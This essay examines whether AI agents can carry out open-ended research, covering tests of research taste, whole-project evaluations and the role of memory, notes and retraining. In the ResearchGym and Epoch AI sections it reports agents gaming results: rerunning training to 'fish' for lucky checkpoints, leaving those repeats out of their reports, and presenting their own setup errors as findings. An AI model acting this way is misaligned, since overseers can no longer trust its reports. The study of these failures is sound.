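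One remedy is to carry out ideas chosen at random instead of only those that look best. Researchers at Stanford did this in 2025, after an earlier experiment in which experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. They gave each of 43 researchers a random idea, from the model or from a person, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. When reviewers read the resulting papers, the scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

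Reviews of finished papers are also unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will be accepted.

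### Choosing the next step

Anthropic avoids some of these problems by testing single decisions. Its June 2026 essay describes the method:

1. Take real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher used Claude Code on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing.
2. Find a moment where the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course for a while.
3. Show a model only the work before that moment, and ask what it would do next.
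4. Have a separate Claude, which can see how the session turned out, decide whether the model or the researcher proposed the better step.

Anthropic used 129 such moments. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 64% figure is wide, from about 55% to 72%.

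The test includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, so even a model with worse taste than Anthropic's researchers could often improve on their choices. These figures therefore don't show that Mythos Preview has better taste than the researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models. The selection matters less for that comparison because every model faced the same moments.

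A second concern is that the judge, itself a Claude model, may favour suggestions from other Claude models. To check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, far less often than if it always favoured Claude, although a smaller bias could remain.

A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose a fraction d of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. The model then has the better suggestion in this share of cases:

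0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If one decision in four is a detour, the model wins 31% of the time. It would win half the time only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours. Real sessions contain many middling decisions, which neither set covers, and the essay's 20% figure is for its models in general, not Mythos Preview specifically. Even so, Mythos Preview probably would not have been a better guide than the researchers if it had made every decision. It could still be valuable as a second opinion, provided the researcher can recognise the better suggestion.

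Hindsight also affects both figures. In the first set, the judge knows that the researcher's choice led to a detour, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a longer one. In the second set, the judge knows that the researcher's move worked. The real gap between the two sets may therefore be smaller than the one between 64% and 20%. A better test would pick moments at random and carry out both the researcher's choice and the model's suggestion.

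### Whole projects with a score to beat

Anthropic's models made one decision each, in sessions that a person had steered up to that point. An agent that runs a whole project has to work with the consequences of its own earlier choices.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five such projects from papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. Each project kept the paper's data, scoring scripts and older methods, but left out its new method. An agent had up to 24 hours on a single chip to invent a method that beat the older ones. The paper's own scripts scored the result, because superficial novelty can fool a model judge.

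An agent running GPT-5 beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the human researchers' published method. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which involved testing a method on different datasets, and its results stopped improving after about nine hours. It rushed, managed its time badly, relied too heavily on weak hypotheses and had trouble coordinating parallel experiments. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

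Newer models have had trouble with a similar task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to match SDPO, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper, had no internet access and could each use 3,000 hours of chip time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which seemed to copy earlier work, achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gains after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out.

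Epoch AI then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they also fell short. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. It failed despite having an idea that works, perhaps because it made a mistake in the implementation or gave up before testing the idea properly.

### Whole projects without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions with no score to beat, in what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two still-unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 write its own paper on each. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for chips. One of the original authors then graded each paper as a conference reviewer would.

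The first project was about the structure of a chatbot's personality and how to control it. The second was to build a tool to detect when the character of the data given to a certain kind of neural network had changed. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Both graders liked the literature reviews and found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The personality agent produced a minor result that interested its grader. Its paper's highest score was 3 out of 4, for originality.

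The projects went wrong when the first experiments gave disappointing results. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it settled on one method after five hours. The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial data. It still had 110 hours left, but spent them on a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

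The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This copy never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the previous attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small trials of different ideas, and again contributed nothing new.

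Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed, and some of the team are known for doubting that a runaway intelligence explosion is near. But the graders made specific criticisms, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and the AI reviewers made many of the same ones, so bias alone probably doesn't explain the low marks.

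### A research organisation tests its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work. The October 2026 round covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

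The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, although its own token limit had caused them.

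Hong (2026) included newer models in a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It found that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

### Would learning on the job fix these failures?

Learning on the job would probably help most when an agent forgets its instructions. In the shadow evaluations, agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length early on but later broke them, partly because software had compressed the earlier text to make room in the context window. An agent that had learned the rules permanently might have followed them.

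However, forgetting doesn't seem to have been the main problem. A software bug reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and each time the agent lost context it had built up. If lost context were the main cause, the detector project should have gone noticeably worse, but Kirgis and colleagues saw no corresponding difference in the quality of the papers. This is weak evidence, since there were only two projects.

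Learning during the project would have done little to stop agents from giving up on ideas too early. They gave up within hours, before they had much experience to learn from. They needed a sense of how much evidence it takes to reject an idea. If a small experiment detects a real improvement only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failure will drop about 70% of its good ideas. People learn this judgment over many projects, and a model might learn it in training if developers also tested the abandoned ideas properly and rewarded the right decisions.

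Simple instructions did not solve the problem. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but a copy of the agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. They had also asked Fable 5 to improve the agents' software after the pilot runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single cases, which is much the same mistake the agents were making.

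Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of an article from Nature, cites experts who think software with tighter controls would fix some of the failures. Such controls seem most likely to fix the misuse of time and money, because a program can prevent an agent from finishing early or spending its budget on small trials. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money left, and the agent used up the budget but still produced a poor paper.

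When the agents stuck with weak approaches, they already had the bad reviews in their context windows. Storing the same reviews in the weights would not help an agent that doesn't act on them. Starting several agents afresh and keeping the best result might help. If every run in ResearchGym had a 1-in-15 chance of success (the true chance probably varies a lot from task to task), ten runs would produce at least one success about half the time, and the scoring script would identify it. For research that can't be scored this way, someone would have to read all ten papers to find the best one.

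Better tests would catch many of the misleading results. Software could flag empty answers before an agent interprets them, or repeat each experiment with several random starting points and report the average. Learning on the job could make these failures worse, because an agent that mistakes a setup error for a finding might rely on that false finding in later work.

The case for continual learning is strongest where a project needs a new idea after the obvious ones have failed. The human authors had spent months on their questions, and their later ideas may have depended on what they learned along the way. Kirgis and colleagues mention an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times, kept notes on what they had learned, and did not improve. Sceptics would expect this of models that can't update their weights, but the models may just have taken poor notes.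 Six-day projects can't settle whether models need continual learning to find new ideas, because the agents stopped looking for new approaches on the first day or soon after.

### Will taste arrive later?

The more optimistic of the two readings of this evidence in Anthropic's essay is that taste is one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The rise from 51% to 64% in the next-step test fits this pattern. So does progress in Slay the Spire, a strategy game that also requires planning ahead. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. More reasoning also helps. When Kirgis and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, it skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, though it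 failed in the same basic ways.

On the other reading, the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more data and computing power. If so, AI companies would need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic thinks such a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure is still improving. This is a weak argument about taste, because taste is one of the hardest capabilities to measure. The failures have also persisted. GPT-5 was impatient and trusted weak hypotheses in ResearchGym, and much newer models from two companies had similar problems in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues could not agree whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion.

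Progress in research taste depends largely on whether developers can find a training signal for it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could bring quick progress, since developers could reward agents for work that the reviewer rates highly. Their reviewers correctly rejected the agents' two papers, but both were bad, so the reviewers might reject good papers too. A simple test would be to mix the agents' papers with the original authors' papers, remove the names, and see which ones the reviewers prefer. Even a good reviewer would have weaknesses, and training would reward agents for exploiting them, much as the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment exploited their scoring server. If no such reviewer works, developers will have to train on the outcomes of real projects, which are few and take months.

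## Can long context windows, research logs and retrieval stand in for project memory?

Written records can preserve most of the facts a research project produces, and frozen models with access to them tend to find good solutions sooner. It is much less clear that records lead to better final solutions. In a direct test in late 2026, final results improved substantially for only one of five models.

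The shadow evaluations lasted six days, which is too short to show how much an agent loses over a longer project. Suppose an agent takes over the data-filter project described at the beginning and runs 200 experiments in two months. In experiment 63, it deletes web pages with many repeated lines. A small model trained on the remaining text gets better at predicting ordinary prose but worse at predicting computer code, because the filter also removes good code, which often repeats lines. The agent drops the idea. By experiment 140, it has built a tool that recognises code, so the idea would now work. But the agent will probably return to it only if its context window includes the reason experiment 63 failed.

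### Keeping everything in the context window

An agent could keep the full record of its work in its context window. Epoch AI estimates that a person at work might read 30,000 tokens of text a day, or about three research papers, which adds up to 15 million tokens over 500 days. Including the person's thoughts, at the speed of speech, brings the total to about 100,000 tokens a day, or 35 million a year. Video takes far more space. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens each, 1 million tokens cover about half an hour of computer use.

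The context windows of leading models are much smaller than 15 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* list windows of 1 million, up to 1 million and 1.05 million tokens, respectively. At 30,000 tokens a day, reading alone would fill a million-token window in 33 days. Agents also produce a lot of text themselves. If each of the 200 experiments leaves 50,000 tokens of code, output and reasoning, the full record of 10 million tokens would fill about ten windows.

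When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of 1 million tokens, Epoch AI wrote that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, windows would have passed 15 million tokens within ten months, but these models still have about 1 million. Longer windows are possible. Google's *What is a long context window?* describes successful tests with 10 million tokens on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Epoch AI says that Google held that version back because of its cost.

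Long contexts are expensive because they take up a lot of memory. A transformer stores a set of numbers for every token, in what is called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again each time it generates a new token. Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, stores about 0.33 megabytes per token, so 1 million tokens take up about 330 gigabytes. A 15-million-token context would take up 4.9 terabytes for a single user, about a third of the fast memory in a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Newer designs can store less per token, but the cache still grows with the text.

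Long contexts also slow the model down. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading 15 times as much text takes about 225 times as many comparisons. The chips then have to read the whole cache for every new token the model writes.

An AI company could now easily afford to have the agent reread a full million-token window each time it acts during two months of research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens of new input but only $0.20 per million for text already in the cache. If the agent takes 50 actions per experiment, or 10,000 in all, the rereading costs about $2,000. At the $2 per million that AWS charges for cached long inputs to GPT-6 Astra, it costs about $20,000.

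Models have also become better at finding things in long inputs. In one OpenAI test, a model must reproduce its reply to one of eight nearly identical requests hidden in a long conversation. In conversations of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

But finding a passage is easier than acting sensibly on a long history. Epoch AI describes models that lost large sums in a simulated vending-machine business well before their context windows were full. It also describes users who start a new chat because the model keeps repeating its earlier mistakes. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of long coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens with many independent attempts. The long sessions improved faster at first but later fell behind,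 so several shorter sessions could achieve more with the same budget.

In a more extreme case that Zhang and colleagues saw, a team of agents trying to speed up a program for graphics chips made its last improvement after 231 million tokens. The run continued to a billion tokens, but the agents kept declaring their solutions optimal and used no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions. Restarting them didn't help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

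### Replacing old text with a summary

When the context window fills up, compaction replaces the older part of the session with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The best-known evidence in its favour comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players must work out the rules. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

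OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and used compaction to summarise old moves instead of dropping them. The model also used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the first score had seriously understated what the model could learn within a game. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change, and much of the gain may have come from keeping the reasoning in full rather than from summarising.

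ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later compared notes with fuller memory in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with retained reasoning and compaction. Astra took good notes, inventing an algebra-like shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the moves it still had to make. But its score with notes depended heavily on how much it reasoned, falling to 17.5% at the low setting. With retained reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

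These games have fixed rules and clear goals, as ARC Prize points out, so a short summary can hold nearly everything that matters. A research project has more details that might matter later, and the agent doesn't know which of them it will need. In the filter project, each window holds about 20 experiments, so the reason experiment 63 failed would have to survive three rounds of compaction before experiment 140. If each round has an 80% chance of keeping it, the chance that it survives all three is 0.8³, or about 51%.

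OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can leave out why a fix failed. It introduced an experimental feature for GPT-6 Astra that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes missed. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) warns that compaction can also erase constraints without any sign. An agent that has lost the rule against tuning on the test data will break it without noticing.

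Some systems therefore keep the state of the task separate from the summary. *HyMem* (2026) tests one such agent on questions that take many steps to answer. Removing the agent's memory management lowered its success rate from 63% to 54% on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark and from 32% to 13.4% on the GAIA benchmark.

### Writing a research log

An agent that keeps a log writes each entry soon after the experiment, before anyone has summarised the details away. The entry for experiment 63 might look like this:

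| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Idea | Delete web pages on which more than 30% of lines repeat |
| Settings | Model with 150 million weights, filter version 4, three random starts |
| Result | Prediction error 0.4% lower on prose, 0.9% higher on code |
| Confidence | Same direction in all three runs |
| Reason for stopping | The filter deletes useful programs |
| When to try again | Once a filter can recognise code and leave it alone |

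At 400 tokens an entry, the log for all 200 experiments is 80,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the context window. An agent planning experiment 140 can read the whole log and see from the last row that the old idea is worth another try. A summary containing only "repeated-line filter: rejected" would discourage it from retrying the idea.

Existing research agents keep similar records. Arbor, the system in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), arranges its experiments in a tree. Each branch stores a hypothesis, the code that tested it, the result and score, related work, and the lesson learned. Coding agents also start each session by reading files of standing instructions, such as where to find the documentation. These files help only if somebody keeps them up to date, and an agent that has read a rule may still break it, as the agents in the shadow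 evaluations did.

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of keeping a research log. The paper's system, Engram, divides a project among agents that work one after another. Each agent saves its code and results in an archive and adds a short summary to a research digest, covering what it tried, what it learned, what didn't work and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context window and reads the digest.

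One task was to find a cheap way to copy large datasets from one cloud data centre to several others within a time limit. Karimi and colleagues ran each version of the system ten times with o3, an older OpenAI model, and compared the versions by the average cost of their best solutions. The best published human method cost $626.

| Version | Average cost |
|---|---|
| One agent in one long session | $902 |
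| One agent whose older context is summarised | $765 |
| A series of agents that pass on only their best code | $700 |
| A series of agents with the digest and the archive | $662 |

Starting afresh with the best code so far accounts for $202 of the $240 improvement between the first and last versions. The written records account for the other $38, which closed about half of the remaining gap to the human method. Removing the digest did more harm than removing the archive, which suggests that an agent benefits more from a short account of what its predecessors learned than from all their raw results.

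The records can also help an agent persist with a good idea that fails at first. In one run, the best cost was $772 when an agent tried a formal optimisation method, and the cost rose to $1,104. A second attempt also failed. The next agent read about both failures, worked out what was missing and cut the cost to $644. In the shadow evaluations, agents dropped promising approaches after similar setbacks.

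### What the log leaves out

After two months, a good researcher on the filter project would have a sense of which results to distrust. Part of that sense is statistical, and a careful log can supply it. Suppose the log shows that scores vary by 0.2% (one standard deviation) when the same experiment starts from different random numbers. A fresh agent can calculate that the difference between two single runs varies by about 0.28%, so a useless change will appear to improve the score by 0.3% or more about 14% of the time. If all 200 experiments tested useless changes with single runs, nearly 30 would appear to produce gains that large. As long as the log records the repeats, the agent doesn't need months of experience to be suspicious of such a gain.

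Clues that nobody thought to record are harder to preserve. The researcher may have noticed that unreliable runs tend to have a small bump early in the loss curve. If the log gives only final scores, the bump is lost. An archive of the full curves would still contain it, but a later agent would have to look for it. The short lead in Collins's laser study was this kind of detail.

A project can also change how a researcher sees the problem. At the start, she might think of each page as either good or junk. By experiment 120, she might think that a page's value depends on what the model has already read, so that a good page becomes junk the second time it appears. She can write this down in one sentence, but the first 119 log entries still use the old categories, and an agent that reads them in order may go back to sorting pages that way. Periodically rewriting the log would help, but it could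 also delete details that seem irrelevant under the new view and turn out to matter later.

### Finding the right entry

When the records no longer fit in the context window, an agent has to search them. In the usual method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software divides the records into passages, finds those that best match a query, and puts them in the window. Agents can also search files by keyword. Either method works well for a question such as "Which learning rate did we use in experiment 63?"

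Retrieval is harder when the agent doesn't know that it should search. An agent that has just built a code detector has no reason to search for repeated lines. In a project with 200 experiments, the agent can avoid this problem by reading the whole log. A laboratory with 200,000 past experiments would need software that brings up the right entry unprompted.

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) tests a second agent that maintains the memory and decides when to remind the working agent. An ordinary retrieval system improved the average score even though it could not decide when a reminder was needed. Showing the working agent the entire memory at every step was sometimes competitive, but the results varied more across kinds of task. Reminders from a second agent with no stored records were unreliable, and on airline tasks they led to worse results than no help.

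### Several agents with one record

A group of agents can share a log so that each learns from the others' failures. In one of Zhang and colleagues' software projects, an agent found an old note and used it to add a missing feature to a later version of the program. But in another project, two agents built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. They duplicated each other's work on the next feature too, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

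Zhang and colleagues' own system gives most agents very little to read. Software stores all the programs and results, and every agent starts each turn with an empty context window. An agent called the Advisor sees a summary of the whole project and assigns experiments. Each Worker sees only the task, its assignment, its own best program and the feedback from its last trial. On a task that involved making a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible, the system reached an average of 1,112 cycles with a budget of a billion tokens, compared with 1,276 for the best of three rival systems.

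In a later version, the Workers could read the full record of the project and see each other's current programs. This version was only 5 to 11 cycles worse after another 100 million tokens, but 224 cycles worse after a full run of a billion tokens. The 224-cycle figure comes from a single run, but it suggests that the harm from unfocused reading builds up over time, so short tests would miss it.

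A record is still useful to agents, since the Advisor's choices depend on one. When Zhang and colleagues took away the Advisor's prepared summary and let it search the full record instead, progress slowed in every comparison. But all their tasks had automatic scores, so the software could always identify the best program. In the filter project, somebody would have to decide which of 200 noisy results belonged in the summary.

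### Does experience improve the results?

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether frozen models get better at research tasks as they work through a series of related ones. The tasks included forecasting electricity use and finding the formula behind a set of measurements. The agent either kept its conversation, code and results from one task to the next or started each task from scratch. Each series had three to five tasks, which normally lasted 30 minutes each.

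The agents with experience found good solutions earlier. A quarter of the way through a task, their best solution was ahead by an average of 24 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. The table shows the effect on the quality of the final solution.

| Model | Change in final score from keeping experience |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.4 |
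| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.9 |

Almost all of the advantage came from a faster or better start. Kimi K3, for example, produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. The agents could reuse code and methods, but they were no better at improving a solution once they had one. When Qin and colleagues compared them only from their first working solution onwards, adjusting for that solution's quality and the number of later attempts, none of the five did better with experience.

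In a second experiment, each agent started every task with an empty context window and received only cards summarising lessons from earlier experiments, including the evidence for each lesson, how far it applied and when it might fail. Some agents got cards from related tasks and others from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final results about as much as the related ones. These two models may have gained mainly from general advice about running experiments rather than from facts about the problem.

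Old lessons also did harm. Very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model. People can become attached to familiar methods too, so learning on the job would not necessarily solve this problem.

These tasks were much shorter than a research project, and most of the comparisons used a single pair of runs. An agent starting from scratch can rediscover in 30 minutes most of what it would have learned from an earlier 30-minute task. Repeating two months of experiments would take far longer, so records could be much more useful in a long project. On the artificial tasks, where Qin and colleagues controlled what the problems had in common, four of the five models did gain more from experience on later tasks than on the first.

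### Are good notes enough?

Some people expect notes and long context windows to provide most of the benefits of continual learning without a breakthrough in updating weights, an approach they call prosaic continual learning. After each task, an agent would write a few short memories, which stay in its context window permanently, and detailed documentation, which it can look up. Suppose it has a window of 1 million tokens and reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, a new model may be available to read the old memories and compress them further.

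On this view, notes have worked poorly so far because writing them is hard. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and guess how the copy will interpret a short note about it. Developers could train this skill directly. One model would do a task and write notes, and other copies would use those notes to attempt similar and different tasks. Training would reward the notes that helped most and penalize length. Including different tasks would teach the copies to ignore notes that don't apply.

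Supporters also point out that people can hold only about ten things in mind at once, so they have to store what they learn in long-term memory. A model with a million tokens in its context window may not need to, so research agents might manage without learning as people do. Amodei, as described earlier, has made a similar case for in-context learning.

Epoch AI suggests that a model could use idle time to connect and reorganise its notes. It could also store its experience as a trained key-value cache, which would hold more than a written summary without changing the model's weights.

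The main objection, as in Patel's saxophone comparison, is that notes add information but not skill. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly argues that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones. This is similar to the sceptics' argument about imitation, but milder.

That essay describes an experiment that supports the objection. A small model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost most of its ability in the first language when it moved on to the second. When researchers added layers that updated their own weights at different speeds, the model kept nearly all of its ability in both. Larger models may be better at keeping two languages apart in context, so the result doesn't show that notes must fail in the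 same way.

Qin and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since experience gave their agents a better start but did not make them better at making progress. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading models on 36 long research and engineering tasks and found that the best solutions mostly adapted or combined known techniques. We would expect this if the objection were right, but most research published by people would also fit that description.

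GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against this objection. With retained reasoning and compaction, Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It became skilled at each game without any change to its weights, so the objection can't be true of all skills. It might still be true of skills that take months to acquire or depend on ideas the model can't express.

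In the filter project, even the changed view of junk relies only on the ordinary concepts of a page, a dataset and what a model has already read. A fresh copy of the model could understand it from one sentence. But the copy might lack the habit of applying it, such as recognizing without being told which of the next ten filters are no longer worth testing. Published tests have not run long enough to show whether a well-kept log can supply that habit. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, an agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning and asked a person for help about two dozen times.

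## Can learning between model generations replace learning within one model?

Learning between model generations can replace only part of what a person learns on the job. A new model starts with better methods and broader skills than its predecessor, but in 2026 lessons from the predecessor's work took four to five months on average to reach it. Many project-specific details are out of date by then, so agents still need notes in the meantime.

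### How one generation improves the next

The data-filter project from earlier sections can show how the loop works:

1. A frozen model runs the filter experiments under a researcher's direction.
2. The team adopts the filter that works best. It can also turn the experiment records into training text, and turn the mistakes into training environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scores.
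3. The company trains a successor with the new filter, text and environments.
4. The successor replaces the old model in the laboratory and does the next round of experiments better.

Parts of this loop already exist. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself".

The filter improves the algorithm used to train the successor, so the successor learns more from the same computing power, even if nothing in its training data mentions the filter. This doesn't require any model to remember the project, but it passes on only what the team adopted.

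The filter's code does not show why experiment 63 failed. The reason can get into the successor's weights only through training, either on a text about the experiment or on a practice task where the model has to notice that a filter is deleting useful programs. The text teaches one fact, while the task might teach a habit of checking that also helps with other filters.

Training data probably already includes some experience of this kind. Anthropic lists private datasets and synthetic data from other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and says the mix may include bug reports and user data. But a small amount of text has little effect on a large model. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the filter project's 80,000-token log would be one token in 125 million, so the developers would have to repeat the log or rewrite it in many forms. They may also want to keep secret results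 out of a model they sell.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar point about new research techniques. It points out that today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and codebases as well as the original paper. No such material exists for a technique that a model has just invented, so that model's successors may be worse at using it than at using older techniques. Forethought calls this handicap a "paradigm tax". The Epoch AI test described earlier fits this argument, since Claude Fable 5.1 failed to reproduce SDPO even though its training data probably included the SDPO paper.

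AI companies could reduce the handicap by having models write many varied examples of each new technique, or by finding training methods that need fewer examples. Forethought expects the handicap to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because every new technique would come with roughly the same handicap. That depends on how much computing power the teaching takes. If each technique takes a fixed amount to teach and techniques arrive at an increasing rate, a growing share of the company's chips will go to teaching them, unless the teaching also becomes more efficient.

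### How long experience has to wait

Suppose a company starts training a new generation every C months, and each one takes T months to train and release. An experiment that finishes just before a start waits almost no time to get into the training data, and one that finishes just after a start waits C months. The average wait is C/2, and training and release add T:

average delay = C/2 + T

If C is 4 and T is 2, the average is four months, and individual lessons take between two and six.

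These values can be checked against Anthropic's published dates. The table shows the time from the end of the last month of training data, as listed in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, to each model's release.

| Model | Training data up to | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | April 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
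| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 months |

The three Fable models came out 12 and 10 weeks apart. In early 2026, OpenAI's releases were even closer together, with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. Judging by release dates alone, a C of four months looks too long.

But a new release doesn't always contain newer data. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have data up to January 2026, five months later than the previous generation, Opus 4.6, whose data ends in August 2025. The Fable line's cutoff then moved another five months, to June. For experience, C was therefore closer to five months than to three. With the shortest gap of two months, the average delay is 4.5 months, slightly longer than in the example.

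New models can benefit from better algorithms sooner, because a company can improve its later training stages without collecting new general data. Fable 5.2 probably improved on Fable 5.1 partly in this way, since both have the same data cutoff.

The delay can also be much longer than average. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for all four models in its current line-up. So by early December, anything a research agent learned at the start of July had already been delayed by five months. These dates may overstate the delay inside the company, where staff use models before release and can add recent practice tasks late in training.

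### Which lessons are still useful

Whether a four-month delay matters depends on how quickly a lesson goes out of date. If half of the remaining useful lessons of a certain kind become useless every h months, the share still useful after four months is 0.5^(4/h). The half-lives in this table are illustrative guesses.

| Kind of knowledge | Assumed half-life | Still useful after 4 months |
|---|---|---|
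| A bug in this week's code | 1 week | Almost none |
| Which machines in this cluster are unreliable | 1 month | 6% |
| Which ideas failed in this project, and why | 4 months | 50% |
| How to tell a data error from a real effect | 2 years | 89% |

Retraining is best suited to the last row. Debugging methods and habits of statistical caution stay useful for years and appear in many projects, so the training data can contain thousands of examples. Retraining is less useful for a bug found this week, because the bug provides only one example and someone will have fixed it by the time the next model arrives.

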